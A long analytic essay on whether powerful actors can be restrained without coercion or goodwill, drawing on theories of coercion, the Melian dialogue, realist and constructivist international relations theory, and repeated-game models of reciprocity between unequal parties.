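# Can powerful actors be restrained without coercion or goodwill?

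## Coercion, goodwill and the other reasons to hold back

Political philosophers and scholars of international relations have long asked what keeps a powerful actor from taking all it can. The actor may be an empire beside a small state, a king among his subjects, or a company that controls a technology other people depend on. Two familiar explanations are that the powerful hold back because somebody can hurt them if they don't, or because they care about justice or the people in their power.

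A weak party often can't rely on coercion or goodwill, because it has no army worth fearing and no good reason to trust the other side's character. Realists, who explain how states act by their power, conclude that such a party is not safe. Their classic text is Thucydides' dialogue between Athens and the small island of Melos. Liberal and institutional writers answer that the powerful usually want something the weak can refuse them, such as trade, credit, labour or trust, and that the fear of losing it can be enough to restrain them.

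This dispute is partly about facts and partly about the meaning of words. Restraint means not using an advantage that one could use and would gain from in the short run. A state that ignores a barren rock because it has nothing worth taking is not showing restraint. Goodwill is concern for others or for justice that would hold an actor back even if it would lose nothing by breaking the limit. A limit is voluntary if the party that adopted it can drop it by its own decision, as a company can usually amend its own policies. A limit is binding if a party that breaks it faces a loss or an obstacle that it cannot remove by its own decision. A promise that rests on goodwill alone is therefore a voluntary limit, however sincere.

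Coercion is harder to define, and much of the answer to the main question hangs on it.

### Threats and their baselines

Modern philosophical work on coercion begins with a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his account. A coerces B if A wants to stop B from doing something and credibly announces a consequence that would make doing it less attractive to B than not doing it, and B holds back at least partly to avoid that consequence.

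An ordinary offer has the same logical form as a threat. A robber could say "your money or your life", and so could a drug company selling a cure. Telling offers from threats requires a baseline, a situation to compare with what happens to the target if it refuses. Someone who refuses the robber ends up worse off than people normally are when they walk home with their wallets, while someone who refuses a travel agent just goes without a holiday.

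Nozick took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* distinguishes two senses of "expected", a statistical baseline (what usually happens) and a moral one (what ought to happen). The two give different results in Nozick's own example. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason says one day that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs some task. This is an offer relative to what usually happens, but a threat relative to what ought to happen. Nozick decided such cases by the preference of the person receiving the proposal. The slave would rather live in the world without beatings, so the owner is threatening him.

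Other philosophers found this unsatisfactory. Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is an unstable baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer, as the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) puts it. David Zimmerman imagined a destitute person on an island who accepts work for very low pay. If the employer has also prevented anyone from building boats, Zimmerman thought the offer coercive, because the worker could have left without that interference. Alan Wertheimer, who wrote the standard book on the subject, allowed for several baselines and held that the choice among them depends on what is at issue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*.

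Wertheimer's advice is sensible. The question here is whether a party with no means of attack has any leverage over a stronger one, so the suitable baseline is no dealings between them. Coercion, in the narrow sense used from here on, means getting an actor to comply by threatening to make it worse off than it would be under that baseline. Withdrawal of cooperation means ending dealings from which the other side gains, such as trade, credit, labour or alliance, without attacking it.

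The narrow definition handles most of the philosophers' cases well. The slave would not be beaten if he and his owner had nothing to do with each other, so the owner coerces him, regardless of what the slave prefers. The merchant does not coerce his customers, because they can walk away and be where they would have been without him. The island employer coerces his workers if he stops the boats, and otherwise only exploits them.

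A drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for twenty dollars announces that from now on the addict must also perform some disagreeable task. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts that Nozick thought this a threat. On the narrow definition it is not coercion, because the supplier threatens only to stop supplying. Many readers will feel that this is wrong, and John Stuart Mill would have agreed. He thought that shutting people out of earning a living could constrain them as effectively as prison, and he wrote of the "moral coercion of public opinion". The narrow definition separates a refusal to deal from an attack, but such a refusal can still be harmful or unfair.

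Most writers from Aquinas through Hobbes and Kant to twentieth-century legal theorists also took the narrow view, tying coercion to force, violence and the threat of them. Anderson (2010) revives this view in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*. He argues against the approach that descends from Nozick, which identifies coercion by pressure on the target's will and so makes it hard to say which pressures are not coercive.

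### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a weak party that cannot threaten a strong one makes a mistake if it settles for the strong one's goodwill. In an interview with Persuasion, he explained that the Romans illustrated what it is to be unfree with the image of a slave whose master is kind and gentle.

Pettit (2026) restates the theory behind the image in *Domination and Subordination*. One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates another if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. His modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker say anything at election time, so the worker speaks freely, but by the employer's permission. Goldwater (2020) explains the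 purpose of the argument in *Freedom and Actual Interference*. If freedom were just the absence of interference, a "lucky slave" with a well-meaning owner would count as free, which Pettit thinks is absurd.

Pettit's argument may not be about safety, since he is concerned with a person's standing rather than the odds of harm. A master whose kindness never fails does his slave no injury, and a slave might reasonably prefer him to a harsh master whom the law partly restrains. But the argument does bear on the odds of harm once the weak party has to plan ahead, because kindness can end after a quarrel or a bad harvest, or when an heir takes over, and the weak party has no way to preserve it.

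Pettit distrusts goodwill, but he allows for remedies other than law and force. In his view, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He accepts that social norms, the wish for esteem and the prospect of ostracism may visibly suffice to keep richer people from using some of their powers. He thinks the law has to define people's basic liberties but need not defend them in every case. He is discussing citizens who share a legal system, though, and ostracism may matter less to a state or a very large company than to a rich neighbour.

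### Reasons for obeying a rule

The political scientist Ian Hurd took up the same problem among states, which have no common government to enforce their rules. In his 1999 article *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, he distinguished three reasons why an actor might obey a rule: coercion (it fears punishment), self-interest (it judges that obeying benefits it) and legitimacy (it believes the rule ought to be obeyed).

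Fear, self-interest and legitimacy should produce different kinds of order. When actors comply out of fear, enforcers have to spend heavily on surveillance, and compliance falls when they stop watching. Self-interested actors keep recalculating and will leave as soon as they find something better, so an order based on interest is weak and can change abruptly when incentives shift. An actor that accepts a rule as legitimate has made it part of how it understands its own interests, so it obeys out of habit and has to think deliberately before disobeying.

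Hurd's distinction between coercion and self-interest is close to the narrow definition but not identical to it. He grants that both are matters of prudence. But coercion leaves an actor worse off than it was before, even if giving in was sensible, whereas a self-interested actor does better by complying than by any other available option. He compares the actor's position with its earlier one, not with what it would be without any dealings. Since he also limits coercion to physical violence, the loss of a trading partner falls under self-interest for him too.

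Legitimacy in his sense differs from kindness. A government may stay behind its border because it believes that states ought to respect borders, even if it feels nothing for the people on the other side. But the two share the features that matter to a weak party. Either would hold the strong actor back even if a breach carried no penalty, and the weak party can neither verify it from outside nor produce it when needed. This report therefore treats legitimacy as a steadier kind of goodwill.

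Hurd's list covers reasons for obeying, but an actor may also be restrained because it has lost the ability to do otherwise. Sometimes an outsider takes that ability away. Kiener calls locking someone up physical coercion, and contrasts it with volitional coercion, which works through the victim's choice. Sometimes the actor removes its own ability, by destroying the means of acting or handing them to someone else.

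These motives can all produce the same conduct, which makes them hard to tell apart in the historical record. A king who repaid his bankers may have feared that they would refuse the next loan, that their friends would take up arms, or that God would punish him. Hurd considered five ways to identify the motive: measuring how often actors comply, asking them why they complied, studying their excuses when they did not, seeing whether other powers defend a threatened institution, and eliminating rival explanations. He found none of them decisive. Leaders' own accounts are particularly suspect, since some want to look like good citizens and others like hard-headed operators. He argued that no motive should therefore be the default. Assuming coercion until others prove that ideas matter is no better justified than assuming legitimacy. Liberal and realist writers alike can always invent a self-interested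 story for an action, but that does not make the story true.

### Four hard examples

A bank could gain for a day by refusing to pay depositors who ask for their money. In most countries a court would then force it to pay, which is coercion. Even without courts, the bank would have a reason to pay, because depositors who heard of a refusal would take their savings elsewhere and no new ones would come. This restrains the bank without goodwill from the banker or coercion in the narrow sense. Whether a threat is coercive in that sense depends on whether it would leave the bank worse off than having no further dealings with the depositors from that moment on. Depositors who collect what is theirs and leave put the bank in exactly that position, even if they all leave at once and the bank collapses, ending up worse off than if it had never opened.

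The theories disagree about a boycott of an abusive employer. His customers usually buy from him but have no duty to, so the statistical and moral baselines differ. Nozick's rule then uses the baseline the employer prefers, in which they keep buying, so the boycott is a threat. For Wertheimer it is not, because a threat proposes to make someone worse off than he ought to be, and nobody owes the employer their custom. Pettit counts attaching a new penalty to an option as interference, so on his account the boycotters interfere. Real boycotts often combine customers and workers staying away with blocking the employer's gates or frightening off other buyers. On the narrow definition, only the blocking and frightening are coercive, because they leave him worse off than if he had nothing to do with the boycotters.

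A king who governs mildly because he fears revolt is a clearer case of coercion. Rebels may kill him or drive him out, which is far worse for him than having no dealings with them, so realists can cite the case in support of their view. It would be different if his subjects only stopped paying taxes and serving in his army. He might still fall, but he would have lost only what they had been giving him.

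The last example is a state that has destroyed its own weapons. Its neighbours are safe from those weapons whatever it now wants or fears. Strictly speaking, the state showed restraint when it gave up the power to attack, and no longer does now that it lacks that power. Whether the limit is binding depends on how easily the state can rearm. If it kept the factories and the engineers, it can choose to rearm, so the limit is voluntary, but rearming would take time. That delay may be very useful to a neighbour that can use it to find allies.

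If coercion covered every threat to leave an actor worse off than it expected to be, the bank, the employer and the king would all be acting under coercion. The only remaining case would be the disarmed state, which has no choice to make. It would then follow from the definition, without any historical evidence, that the powerful can hardly ever be restrained without coercion or goodwill. On the narrow definition, the bank and the employer show that such restraint is possible, but not that it is common or that it works on actors much stronger than a bank.

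The narrow definition also marks a practical difference between withdrawing and attacking. A party that withdraws can only deprive the other side of the gains from dealing with it, while the harm an attacker can do isn't capped in this way. Withdrawal will therefore deter a strong actor only if those gains are worth more to it than what it would get by breaking the limit, so a party that contributes nothing can't deter it by withdrawing.

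### Payoffs, promises and two games

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, deals with comparisons like these. A payoff is the value an actor places on the outcome of everyone's choices, including any value it places on other people's welfare. A self-enforcing limit is one that each party prefers to keep even without an outside enforcer, given how the others would respond to a breach. The bank without courts operates under such a limit as long as it values its future business more than the money in the vault.

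Self-enforcing limits matter most under anarchy, which in international relations means the absence of an authority above states that can enforce agreements, rather than chaos. Hurd disputes the label, arguing that a rule states accept as legitimate already has authority over them. That may be right about authority, but a rule's legitimacy does not provide anyone to enforce it.

Without an enforcer, promises are hard to rely on, for a reason Hobbes gave in the seventeenth century. Many bargains require one side to act before the other, and "he that performs first has no assurance the other will perform after". Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign with the power to punish. The alternative is a credible commitment, a promise that others have reason to believe its maker will keep when the time comes. Even a dishonest maker's promise can be credible if breaking it would by then leave the maker worse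 off than keeping it, or if the maker has given up the power to break it.

Two simple games describe what can go wrong between parties who would both gain from holding back. Two states, for example, must each decide whether to seize the other's merchant ships. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by seizing, whatever the other does. A state that seizes gets free cargo if the other holds back, and avoids losing ships with none in return if the other seizes. So both seize, though both would be better off if neither did.

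In an assurance game, the same two states value open trade more than stolen cargo. Each prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too, but mistrust alone can still lead both to seize ships, because each expects to lose its own otherwise. Inspections or a record of kept promises can solve this problem by giving each side grounds for confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence would only show each side that it could seize the other's ships while keeping its own, so the payoffs would have to change before either held back.

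## The realist argument that the strong cannot be relied on

### Melos, 416 BC

In the summer of 416 BC, during an uneasy peace in the war between Athens and Sparta, an Athenian force landed on Melos, a small island in the Aegean. The Melians were descended from Spartan colonists and, unlike the other islanders, had refused to submit to Athens. They stayed neutral until the Athenians plundered their land, then became openly hostile. In *The Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides lists thirty-eight ships, about 1,500 allied heavy infantry, and an Athenian heavy infantry force of 1,600 in Richard Crawley's translation or 1,200 in Benjamin Jowett's version of *The Melian Dialogue*.

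The generals sent envoys before doing any damage. The Melian leaders heard them in private rather than before the people, and Thucydides sets out the conversation like the script of a play. He was in exile at the time and cannot have been there. He says he wrote speeches partly from reports and partly from what he thought the occasion called for, so the exchange is better evidence of how he understood Athenian power than of what anyone said.

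The Athenian envoys began by ruling out arguments about justice. They would not claim that beating the Persians gave them a right to their empire, and they asked the Melians not to argue that Melos had done Athens no wrong. They said both sides knew that justice counts only when the parties are evenly matched, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must", a line that politicians were still quoting in 2026.

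The Melians agreed to talk about interest, and tried to show that Athens had an interest in fairness. They argued that everyone benefits from being able to appeal to what is right when in danger, and that Athens might one day badly need this protection itself, since its fall would bring the heaviest vengeance. The Athenian envoys replied that a defeated power has less to fear from a rival like Sparta than from subjects who overthrow their rulers, and that Athens would take the risk.

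The Melians asked whether they could stay neutral, as friends of Athens and allies of neither side. The Athenian envoys replied that Melian friendship would hurt Athens more than Melian hatred. Their subjects believed that Athens left a state alone only when it was afraid to attack, so they would take the friendship as proof of weakness. The Melians warned that other neutral states would see what happened to Melos, expect to be next and become enemies of Athens. The envoys answered that free cities on the mainland worried them little and would be slow to take precautions. They worried more about islanders outside the empire and resentful subjects inside it.

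The Melians still hoped that fortune might favour the smaller side, that the gods would help just men against unjust ones, and that Sparta would aid its kin, if only from shame. The Athenian envoys said that gods and men alike rule wherever they can, by a necessary law of their nature, and that the Melians would do the same with the same power. They added that the Spartans were more apt than any other people to call whatever suited them honourable. The Melians answered that even if Sparta cared only for its interests, it would have to rescue its colonists or lose the confidence of its friends in Greece. The envoys replied that a prospective ally looks at the strength of those who ask for help, and that Sparta would not cross to an island while Athens ruled the sea. They ended by offering to let Melos keep its territory if it became an ally and paid tribute.

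The Melians refused to give up a freedom they had held for seven hundred years, and the Athenians walled in the city. The Melians twice captured part of the Athenian siege lines, but Sparta never came to help. It put up with Athenian raids from Pylos without breaking off its treaty with Athens, and it marched an army towards Argos but turned back at the frontier because the sacrifices were unfavourable. That winter Athens sent reinforcements, someone inside betrayed the city, and the Melians surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery and settled five hundred colonists on the island.

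Nearly all the Melians' warnings had been about force: vengeance after a defeat, attacks by frightened neutrals, and a Spartan rescue. They couldn't make these threats credible because others would have had to carry them out. They also had very little to withdraw. An independent Melos paid Athens nothing, and the Athenian envoys thought its friendship would harm them. The envoys admitted that Athens would gain by sparing the city as a tributary, but the gain was too small to give the Melians any leverage.

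Writers who hope to restrain the powerful without force usually count on reputation, but the Athenian envoys at Melos cared a great deal about reputation, and it made them harsher. Athens held its subjects by fear, so the envoys thought any sign of mildness would weaken its control. A leading state whose partners stay because they profit would instead worry that harshness might drive them away. Melos is therefore good evidence of how an empire that rules by fear treats a weak neutral, but weaker evidence about other kinds of dominant power.

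### Did Thucydides agree with the Athenians?

The historian passes no judgement on the killing, but other parts of his history make it hard to believe that he simply endorsed what the envoys said. Readers nevertheless often take their words for his own opinion.

Eleven years earlier the city of Mytilene, on Lesbos, had revolted against Athens and lost. The Athenian assembly voted to kill all its men and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order, but had second thoughts the next day. Cleon, who had proposed the massacre, told the assembly that its empire was a tyranny and that pity would ruin it. His opponent Diodotus argued that the assembly should decide by what was useful to Athens, whatever the Mytileneans deserved, and he made no plea for mercy. If rebels expected to die even after surrendering, he said, they would hold out, and Athens would pay for long sieges and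 win ruined cities that yielded no revenue. Diodotus won by a narrow margin, and a second ship arrived just in time to stop the massacre. The Athenians still executed the ringleaders, more than a thousand on the usual reading of the text.

Here the strong did less than they could because they were persuaded that restraint was in their interest. Part of the argument rested on fear of force, since long sieges are costly. But it also rested on the tribute they would lose by destroying the city, a reason that involves neither coercion nor goodwill. This argument saved people who had surrendered and would go on being useful as subjects, but it would not have secured anyone's independence.

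Directly after Melos, Thucydides turns to Sicily, which the Athenians set out to conquer in 415 BC. By 413 they had lost almost the entire expedition. They had warned the Melians against relying on hope, yet they risked a fleet on an island that most of them knew little about, and their general Nicias, retreating with a beaten army, told his men to hope for the pity of the gods. Many neutrals now decided to join the war against Athens, reasoning that it would have attacked them next if it had won in Sicily. The Melians had predicted something like this. But the neutrals moved only once Athens looked weak, so their fear made a later defeat worse for Athens without restraining it while it was strong.

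The Melians' point about common protection also came to apply to Athens itself. When Athens lost the war, its people expected to suffer what they had done to Melos, according to the historian Xenophon. Corinth and Thebes wanted the city destroyed, but Sparta refused, citing what Athens had done for Greece against the Persians. The Athenian envoys at Melos had declined to make that kind of claim. Sparta may also have wanted a counterweight to Thebes. Either way, the envoys had been right that a rival like Sparta would be less terrible in victory than Athenians might fear.

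Thucydides puts the Sicilian expedition next to Melos because it came next, and he blamed its failure mainly on quarrels among politicians at home, so reading it as a punishment for Melos is too simple. He probably thought that the Athenian envoys at Melos judged Sparta correctly and that Athenians badly overrated what their own power could do. He could hold both opinions without believing that the strong are entitled to what they take.

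### The modern argument

The envoys explained conquest by the nature of gods and men. Thomas Hobbes, who translated Thucydides into English, found a motive for it that even peaceable people would share. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that two people who want the same thing become enemies, and each knows that the other may strike. The safest course, in his view, is to strike first and master as many others as possible. Even people content with what they have can't rely on defence alone, because a few others enjoy conquest and will keep growing stronger. Kings, with no common power over them, live "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours.

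Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), derived competition between states from anarchy, assuming only that states want to survive. John Mearsheimer, in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), drew more aggressive conclusions from similar assumptions.

1. No authority stands above states to enforce agreements or punish aggressors.
2. Every state has some means of harming others.
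3. No state can be certain of another's intentions, and intentions can change.
4. States want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do it.
5. So each state seeks more power than its rivals, and uses its power when it expects to gain, by war if necessary.
6. Institutions reflect the distribution of power and do little on their own account to restrain the powerful.

The first four statements are premises and the last two are conclusions. Mearsheimer stresses that none of his assumptions requires competition by itself, and that survival is a defensive aim. Competition comes from the assumptions combined, even if nobody is wicked. A realist can also accept that a strong neighbour may hold back for decades. The argument is that a weak state can't rely on this, and many examples of restraint would not be enough to refute that.

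### Order among devils

Immanuel Kant argued that order does not depend on good people. He claimed in the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795) that even "a race of devils" could set up a state, provided they were intelligent. Each devil needs general laws to survive but secretly wants to exempt himself from them. A well-designed constitution sets these selfish wishes against one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they had no such wishes.

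Kant's argument removes the need for goodwill but not for coercion, because the devils restrain one another by submitting to coercive laws. It is also unclear what would happen if one devil were much stronger than the rest, since Kant assumes that all of them need the law for their preservation. Hobbes likewise starts from rough equality, because the weakest man can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others, but the Melians could not have destroyed Athens in either way.

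Kant looked to a federation, an equilibrium among competing states, and trade to keep the peace. He rejected a single government over all states because he expected it to become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He thought that the spirit of commerce cannot coexist with war and sooner or later takes hold in every state, so governments would promote peace for the sake of money, without any moral motive. If he was right, trade restrains states without coercion or goodwill.

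States can have real reasons to keep the peace, but Mearsheimer's evidence counts against relying on them, because stronger reasons for war can outweigh them. The European powers cooperated a great deal in the forty years before 1914 and went to war anyway. Kant himself conceded that his guarantee of perpetual peace was not certain enough for anyone to predict the future from it.

### Fear of what others may do

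The realist argument relies heavily on uncertainty about intentions, a point that Alexander Wendt attacks in *Anarchy is what States Make of it* (1992). He observes that a state cannot tell whom to fear from power alone. British missiles, for example, mean something different to the United States than Soviet ones do. Two states meeting for the first time, each wanting only to survive, would have no grounds for assuming the worst. They would respond to each other's first moves, and would learn to treat each other as enemies only after a run of threatening ones. Similarly, Wendt argues, people would respond differently to aliens who destroyed New York with a thousand spaceships than to aliens who arrived in a single ship with a message of peace. He adds that people could not live in a society if they acted only on worst-case possibilities.

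Realists answer that a mistake inside a society is usually survivable, but a state that misjudges an attacker may not survive. Suppose a state sees a 1 per cent chance that its neighbour will attack. It would lose 1,000 in an attack if unarmed and 500 if armed, and arming costs 2. Its expected loss is 10 if it stays unarmed and 7 if it arms, so it arms. But if arming alarms the neighbour and raises the chance of attack to 3 per cent, the expected loss rises to 17, and the state would have been better off unarmed. Realists emphasise the size of the loss, which makes even a small risk worth guarding against, while Wendt emphasises that the risk depends partly on what the state itself does.

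He concedes that a single predator can force everyone else into power politics, because "one predator will best a hundred pacifists" when nobody guarantees their safety. How the other states respond depends on their history with each other. States that already distrust each other will struggle to form an alliance. States that have come to regard each other's security as their own will defend the victim together, though they may still lose if the predator is strong enough.

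Wendt therefore treats self-help, each state looking after its own safety, as something that states have learned and could unlearn. He describes a range of possible systems under anarchy. In a competitive system, one state's gain is another's loss. In a cooperative system, each state treats the security of the others as its responsibility, which amounts to goodwill. An individualistic system falls between the two. Its members are indifferent to one another's security and care about how much they gain, even if others gain more. Wendt thinks these states have more room for collective action than competitive ones, despite their lack of goodwill, because they worry less about relative power. His later book, *Social Theory of International Politics*, describes similar "cultures" of anarchy, named after Hobbes, Locke and Kant, and lists self-restraint among the things that can move states from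 one to another.

His argument shows that anarchy does not logically require mutual fear. It is less useful to a weak state facing a strong one today, because the weak state can't choose their shared history. The realist premise is most persuasive about newcomers and states with a record of aggression, and least persuasive about countries that have long been at peace with each other, such as the United States and Canada.

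Few people dispute that states want to survive, but Mearsheimer counts sovereignty as part of survival, and a community can survive without it. The Athenians offered the Melians survival without independence, but the Melians refused and risked losing both. Neorealists (followers of Waltz, who explain competition by anarchy) add that states which neglect their own safety will disappear, as Melos did. Yet weak states have not always disappeared. Wendt notes that the society of states has supported many countries that became independent through decolonisation, even though some had little capacity of their own.

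### Whether conquest pays

Realists disagree about whether seeking more power makes a state safer. Mearsheimer calls his view offensive realism. Defensive realists, a group in which he includes Waltz, think states mainly want to preserve the existing balance of power.

Robert Jervis explained in the 1970s how a state's efforts to protect itself can leave it less safe, because they frighten its neighbours, who arm or form alliances in response. Scholars call this the security dilemma. Its severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether observers can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Where defence is easier and recognisable, a state can protect itself without threatening anybody. Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* therefore rejects the view that anarchy always forces great powers to seek security at one another's expense. A state that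 wants to be safe should sometimes limit its arms to reassure its rivals. Jervis later wrote in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation* that the dispute is less about how much conflict there is than about whether states that only want security could avoid it.

Mearsheimer objected that the theory in Glaser's book is normative and does not explain anything. Showing that great powers would do better to hold back does not show that they will.

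An essay in Quillette (2023) argued that the imbalance of power between Russia and Ukraine in early 2022 offered Russia just the kind of opportunity that an offensive realist would think it foolish to miss, and that a year later the invasion had been a disaster for Russia's stated aims. If that assessment was right, Russia invaded even though expansion did not benefit it. Mearsheimer and the defensive realists can both reply that their theories allow for miscalculation. But the harm that conquest would do to a strong state protects a weak one only if the strong state foresees it.

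Defensive realism also supports the idea of restraint without coercion less than it may seem to. Defensive realists mostly warn that expansion provokes armed resistance and hostile alliances. A state that holds back because its neighbours would unite and fight is responding to coercion. Other losses from expansion, such as ruined industry or lost trade, would fall on the conqueror even if nobody fought back, and these are the ones that matter for a party with no means of attack.

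### Rules written by the powerful

Mearsheimer accepts that states cooperate. Germany and the Soviet Union combined against Poland in 1939, and the superpowers signed arms control agreements during the Cold War. In his view, such deals last when they roughly match the distribution of power and settle worries about cheating. Concern about relative gains limits cooperation, because a partner that gains more may become a stronger enemy. So does the fear that a state that cheats could win a decisive military advantage before others can respond. He thinks the balance between the two superpowers kept the peace, and that NATO helped to prevent a third world war only as a tool of American power.

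Liberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane assume states are as selfish as realists do, but argue that rules can make cooperation easier by addressing cheating. Mearsheimer answers that they have mostly studied economic and environmental problems and have little to say about cases where states' interests are fundamentally opposed. His objection is fair but limited, because a weak party's dealings with a strong one are often economic.

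Mearsheimer's conclusion about institutions doesn't follow from the fact that powerful states write the rules. A state may design a rule for its own advantage and later find that dropping it would leave it worse off than obeying it. G. John Ikenberry's account of American leadership after 1945 is close to this. John Ruggie replied to Mearsheimer that American policymakers then had institutional aims of their own, in the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and pursued them despite opposition from realists. That counts against the idea that they were only managing a balance of power. Whether the institutions then changed what the United States did is a separate historical question.

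### Do, must and may

The Athenian envoys on Melos, and many people who quote them, conflate three claims: that the strong take what they can, that they have to, and that they are permitted to.

The strong do not always harm the weak when they can, as Mytilene shows. Mearsheimer writes more cautiously that the structure of the system can create incentives for states to behave aggressively "sometimes". This is enough to justify warning the weak, but far from enough to establish that the strong will always act this way.

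If the strong had to act in this way, blaming or advising them would make no sense. Yet Mearsheimer does advise them, writing that great powers that want to survive "should always act like good offensive realists" (quoted in the Quillette essay). This advice is prudential, and it assumes that they could do otherwise. It is also in tension with his complaint that Glaser's theory is normative. Waltz treated necessity as conditional. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, he accepted that a theory no longer applies once its conditions have changed, and asked what kind of change would be large enough.

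Whether the strong may take what they can is a moral question, and the record of what states have done can't answer it. The Athenian envoys refused to discuss whether they were in the right. Hobbes went further and held that where there is no common power there is no law, and so no injustice. Yet even he thought it rational for everyone to seek peace as long as they have hope of obtaining it, and to use war only when they can't. Athens could have had peace with Melos by accepting its offer of neutrality. Hobbes might also be used to defend Athens, because he allowed a ruler to extend his dominion when his safety requires it, and the envoys did say that an independent Melos endangered the empire.

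Moral views about conquest can matter to the weak in practice. Onlookers who think a conquest is wrong may refuse to trade or ally with the conqueror, even if they will not fight him. They would have less reason to refuse if they thought it acceptable for the strong to take whatever they could.

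## Reciprocity between unequal parties

Powerful actors usually deal with the same weaker parties year after year, so taking something today can hurt them later. Two 1984 books by American political scientists, Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* and Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony*, build a theory of restraint on this fact. Both start from the realist premises of selfishness and anarchy and conclude that selfish parties can still observe limits if they expect to meet again.

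In *How to Promote Cooperation*, Axelrod recalled that he came to game theory because he was concerned about international politics, especially the risk of nuclear war. He invited specialists to write computer programs that would play a prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly. A program scored 5 points for cheating a partner that held back, 3 when both held back, 1 when both cheated and 0 for holding back against a cheat. Fourteen entries competed in the first tournament and sixty-two in the second. Tit for Tat, a very short program submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both. It holds back in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. It can never outscore its partner, but it won because so many of the other programs ended up holding back with it, round after round.

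Keohane thought international regimes could help the rich market economies go on cooperating as American dominance declined. He used the term for the rules and procedures that states build up around an issue such as trade, money or oil. Regimes make the next agreement easier to reach and give governments information about what the others are doing. They also link issues, so that a government that cheats on one agreement puts others at risk.

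Every program in Axelrod's tournaments had the same possible payoffs, though, and the governments Keohane studied all had something the United States wanted. It is less clear what happens when one side hardly needs the other.

### When the future outweighs the gain from cheating

In the simplest case, each side holds back until the other cheats, then never holds back again. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. T is what a side gets from cheating a partner that holds back, R is what it gets in a round of mutual restraint, and P is what it gets in a round of mutual hostility. The weight a party gives to the next round relative to this one is w, a number between 0 and 1. The teaching notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* use numbers to compare cheating with continued restraint. In symbols, the comparison is:

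1. A party that holds back for ever gets R + wR + w²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − w).
2. A party that cheats now gets T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + wP/(1 − w).
3. Holding back is at least as good when R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w).
4. Multiplying by 1 − w and rearranging gives w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With Axelrod's payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. The online text *Repeated Games* gets the same figure by computer. A party that values the next round at least half as much as the current one will keep to the limit, even if it cares nothing for its partner.

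The condition is easier to picture with an interest rate. If r is the rate per round and w = 1/(1 + r), the condition becomes r ≤ (R − P)/(T − R). The numerator is what the cheat loses in each later round of hostility, and the denominator is what it gains once by cheating. Both are 2 in the example, so restraint is at least as good as cheating at any interest rate up to 100 per cent a round.

Punishments milder than grim trigger require more patience. If hostility lasts only three rounds after a breach, the threshold rises to about 0.544, and if it lasts two, to about 0.618. The parties must also not know when their dealings will end. If both know which round is the last, each will cheat in it because no punishment can follow. They then have no future cooperation to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

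### A side that hostility hardly hurts

If one side is so strong that it loses almost nothing in a quarrel, its T and R stay at 5 and 3, but its P rises to 2.9. The threshold becomes 2/2.1, about 0.95, so the strong side will keep the limit only at an interest rate of about 5 per cent a round or less. At P = 3 the threshold is 1, which no weight below 1 can reach. If P is above 3, the strong side prefers hostility to mutual restraint. The weak side's patience makes no difference, because the strong side's own payoffs cause the failure.

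A cleverer strategy would not help the weak side either. According to the folk theorem for repeated games, no stable arrangement can give a player less on average than it could guarantee itself by being hostile in every round. A strong side that can guarantee itself more than 3 that way will not keep to a limit that gives it only 3.

This is a precise version of the Athenian envoys' claim at Melos that reciprocity fails when the weak cannot hurt the strong by withholding cooperation. The envoys also said that Melian friendship would harm Athens, which puts Athens's payoff from mutual cooperation (R) below its payoff from mutual defection (P).

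The folk theorem gives a less bleak result for unequal bargains. Two patient players can sustain any average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each gets more than it would from hostility. Suppose the payoff from hostility, P, is 3 for the strong side and 1 for the weak one. Under one possible bargain, the strong side may cheat every fourth round without reprisal but must hold back in the other three. The strong side then averages 3.5 and the weak side 2.25, and the arrangement is stable if both give the future a weight of about 0.82 or more. This is a kind of tribute, and Athens did offer to make Melos a tributary. But the weak side must concede more as hostility becomes less harmful to the strong side. Once the strong side's P passes about 4.3, any bargain it would accept would leave the weak side worse off than hostility, so no bargain is possible.

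Keohane's point about tying issues together suggests an easier solution. Suppose the strong side also earns 0.9 a round from trade with the weak side, and could not gain by cheating on that trade. If the weak side responds to a breach at the border by also ending trade, the strong side loses 1 a round instead of 0.1, and the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.67. Several weak parties can also impose a larger combined loss on the strong one by boycotting it together.

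However, a threat to end dealings has to be believable, and inequality makes it less so. With P at 2.9, the strong side loses 0.1 in each round of hostility, while the weak side, whose P is 1, loses 2. The weak side will be tempted to forgive, and a strong side that expects forgiveness has little to fear. Even if the strong side valued future rounds as much as the present one, cheating would stay profitable unless it expected at least twenty rounds of hostility.

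In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) named the same two influences: cooperation is more likely when exploiting the other side gains little and when mutual noncooperation is very harmful. He added the harm of being exploited and what each side expects the other to do. The formula leaves these out because it assumes that each side knows how patient the other is. A small state that a single breach could destroy may not be able to risk cooperating.

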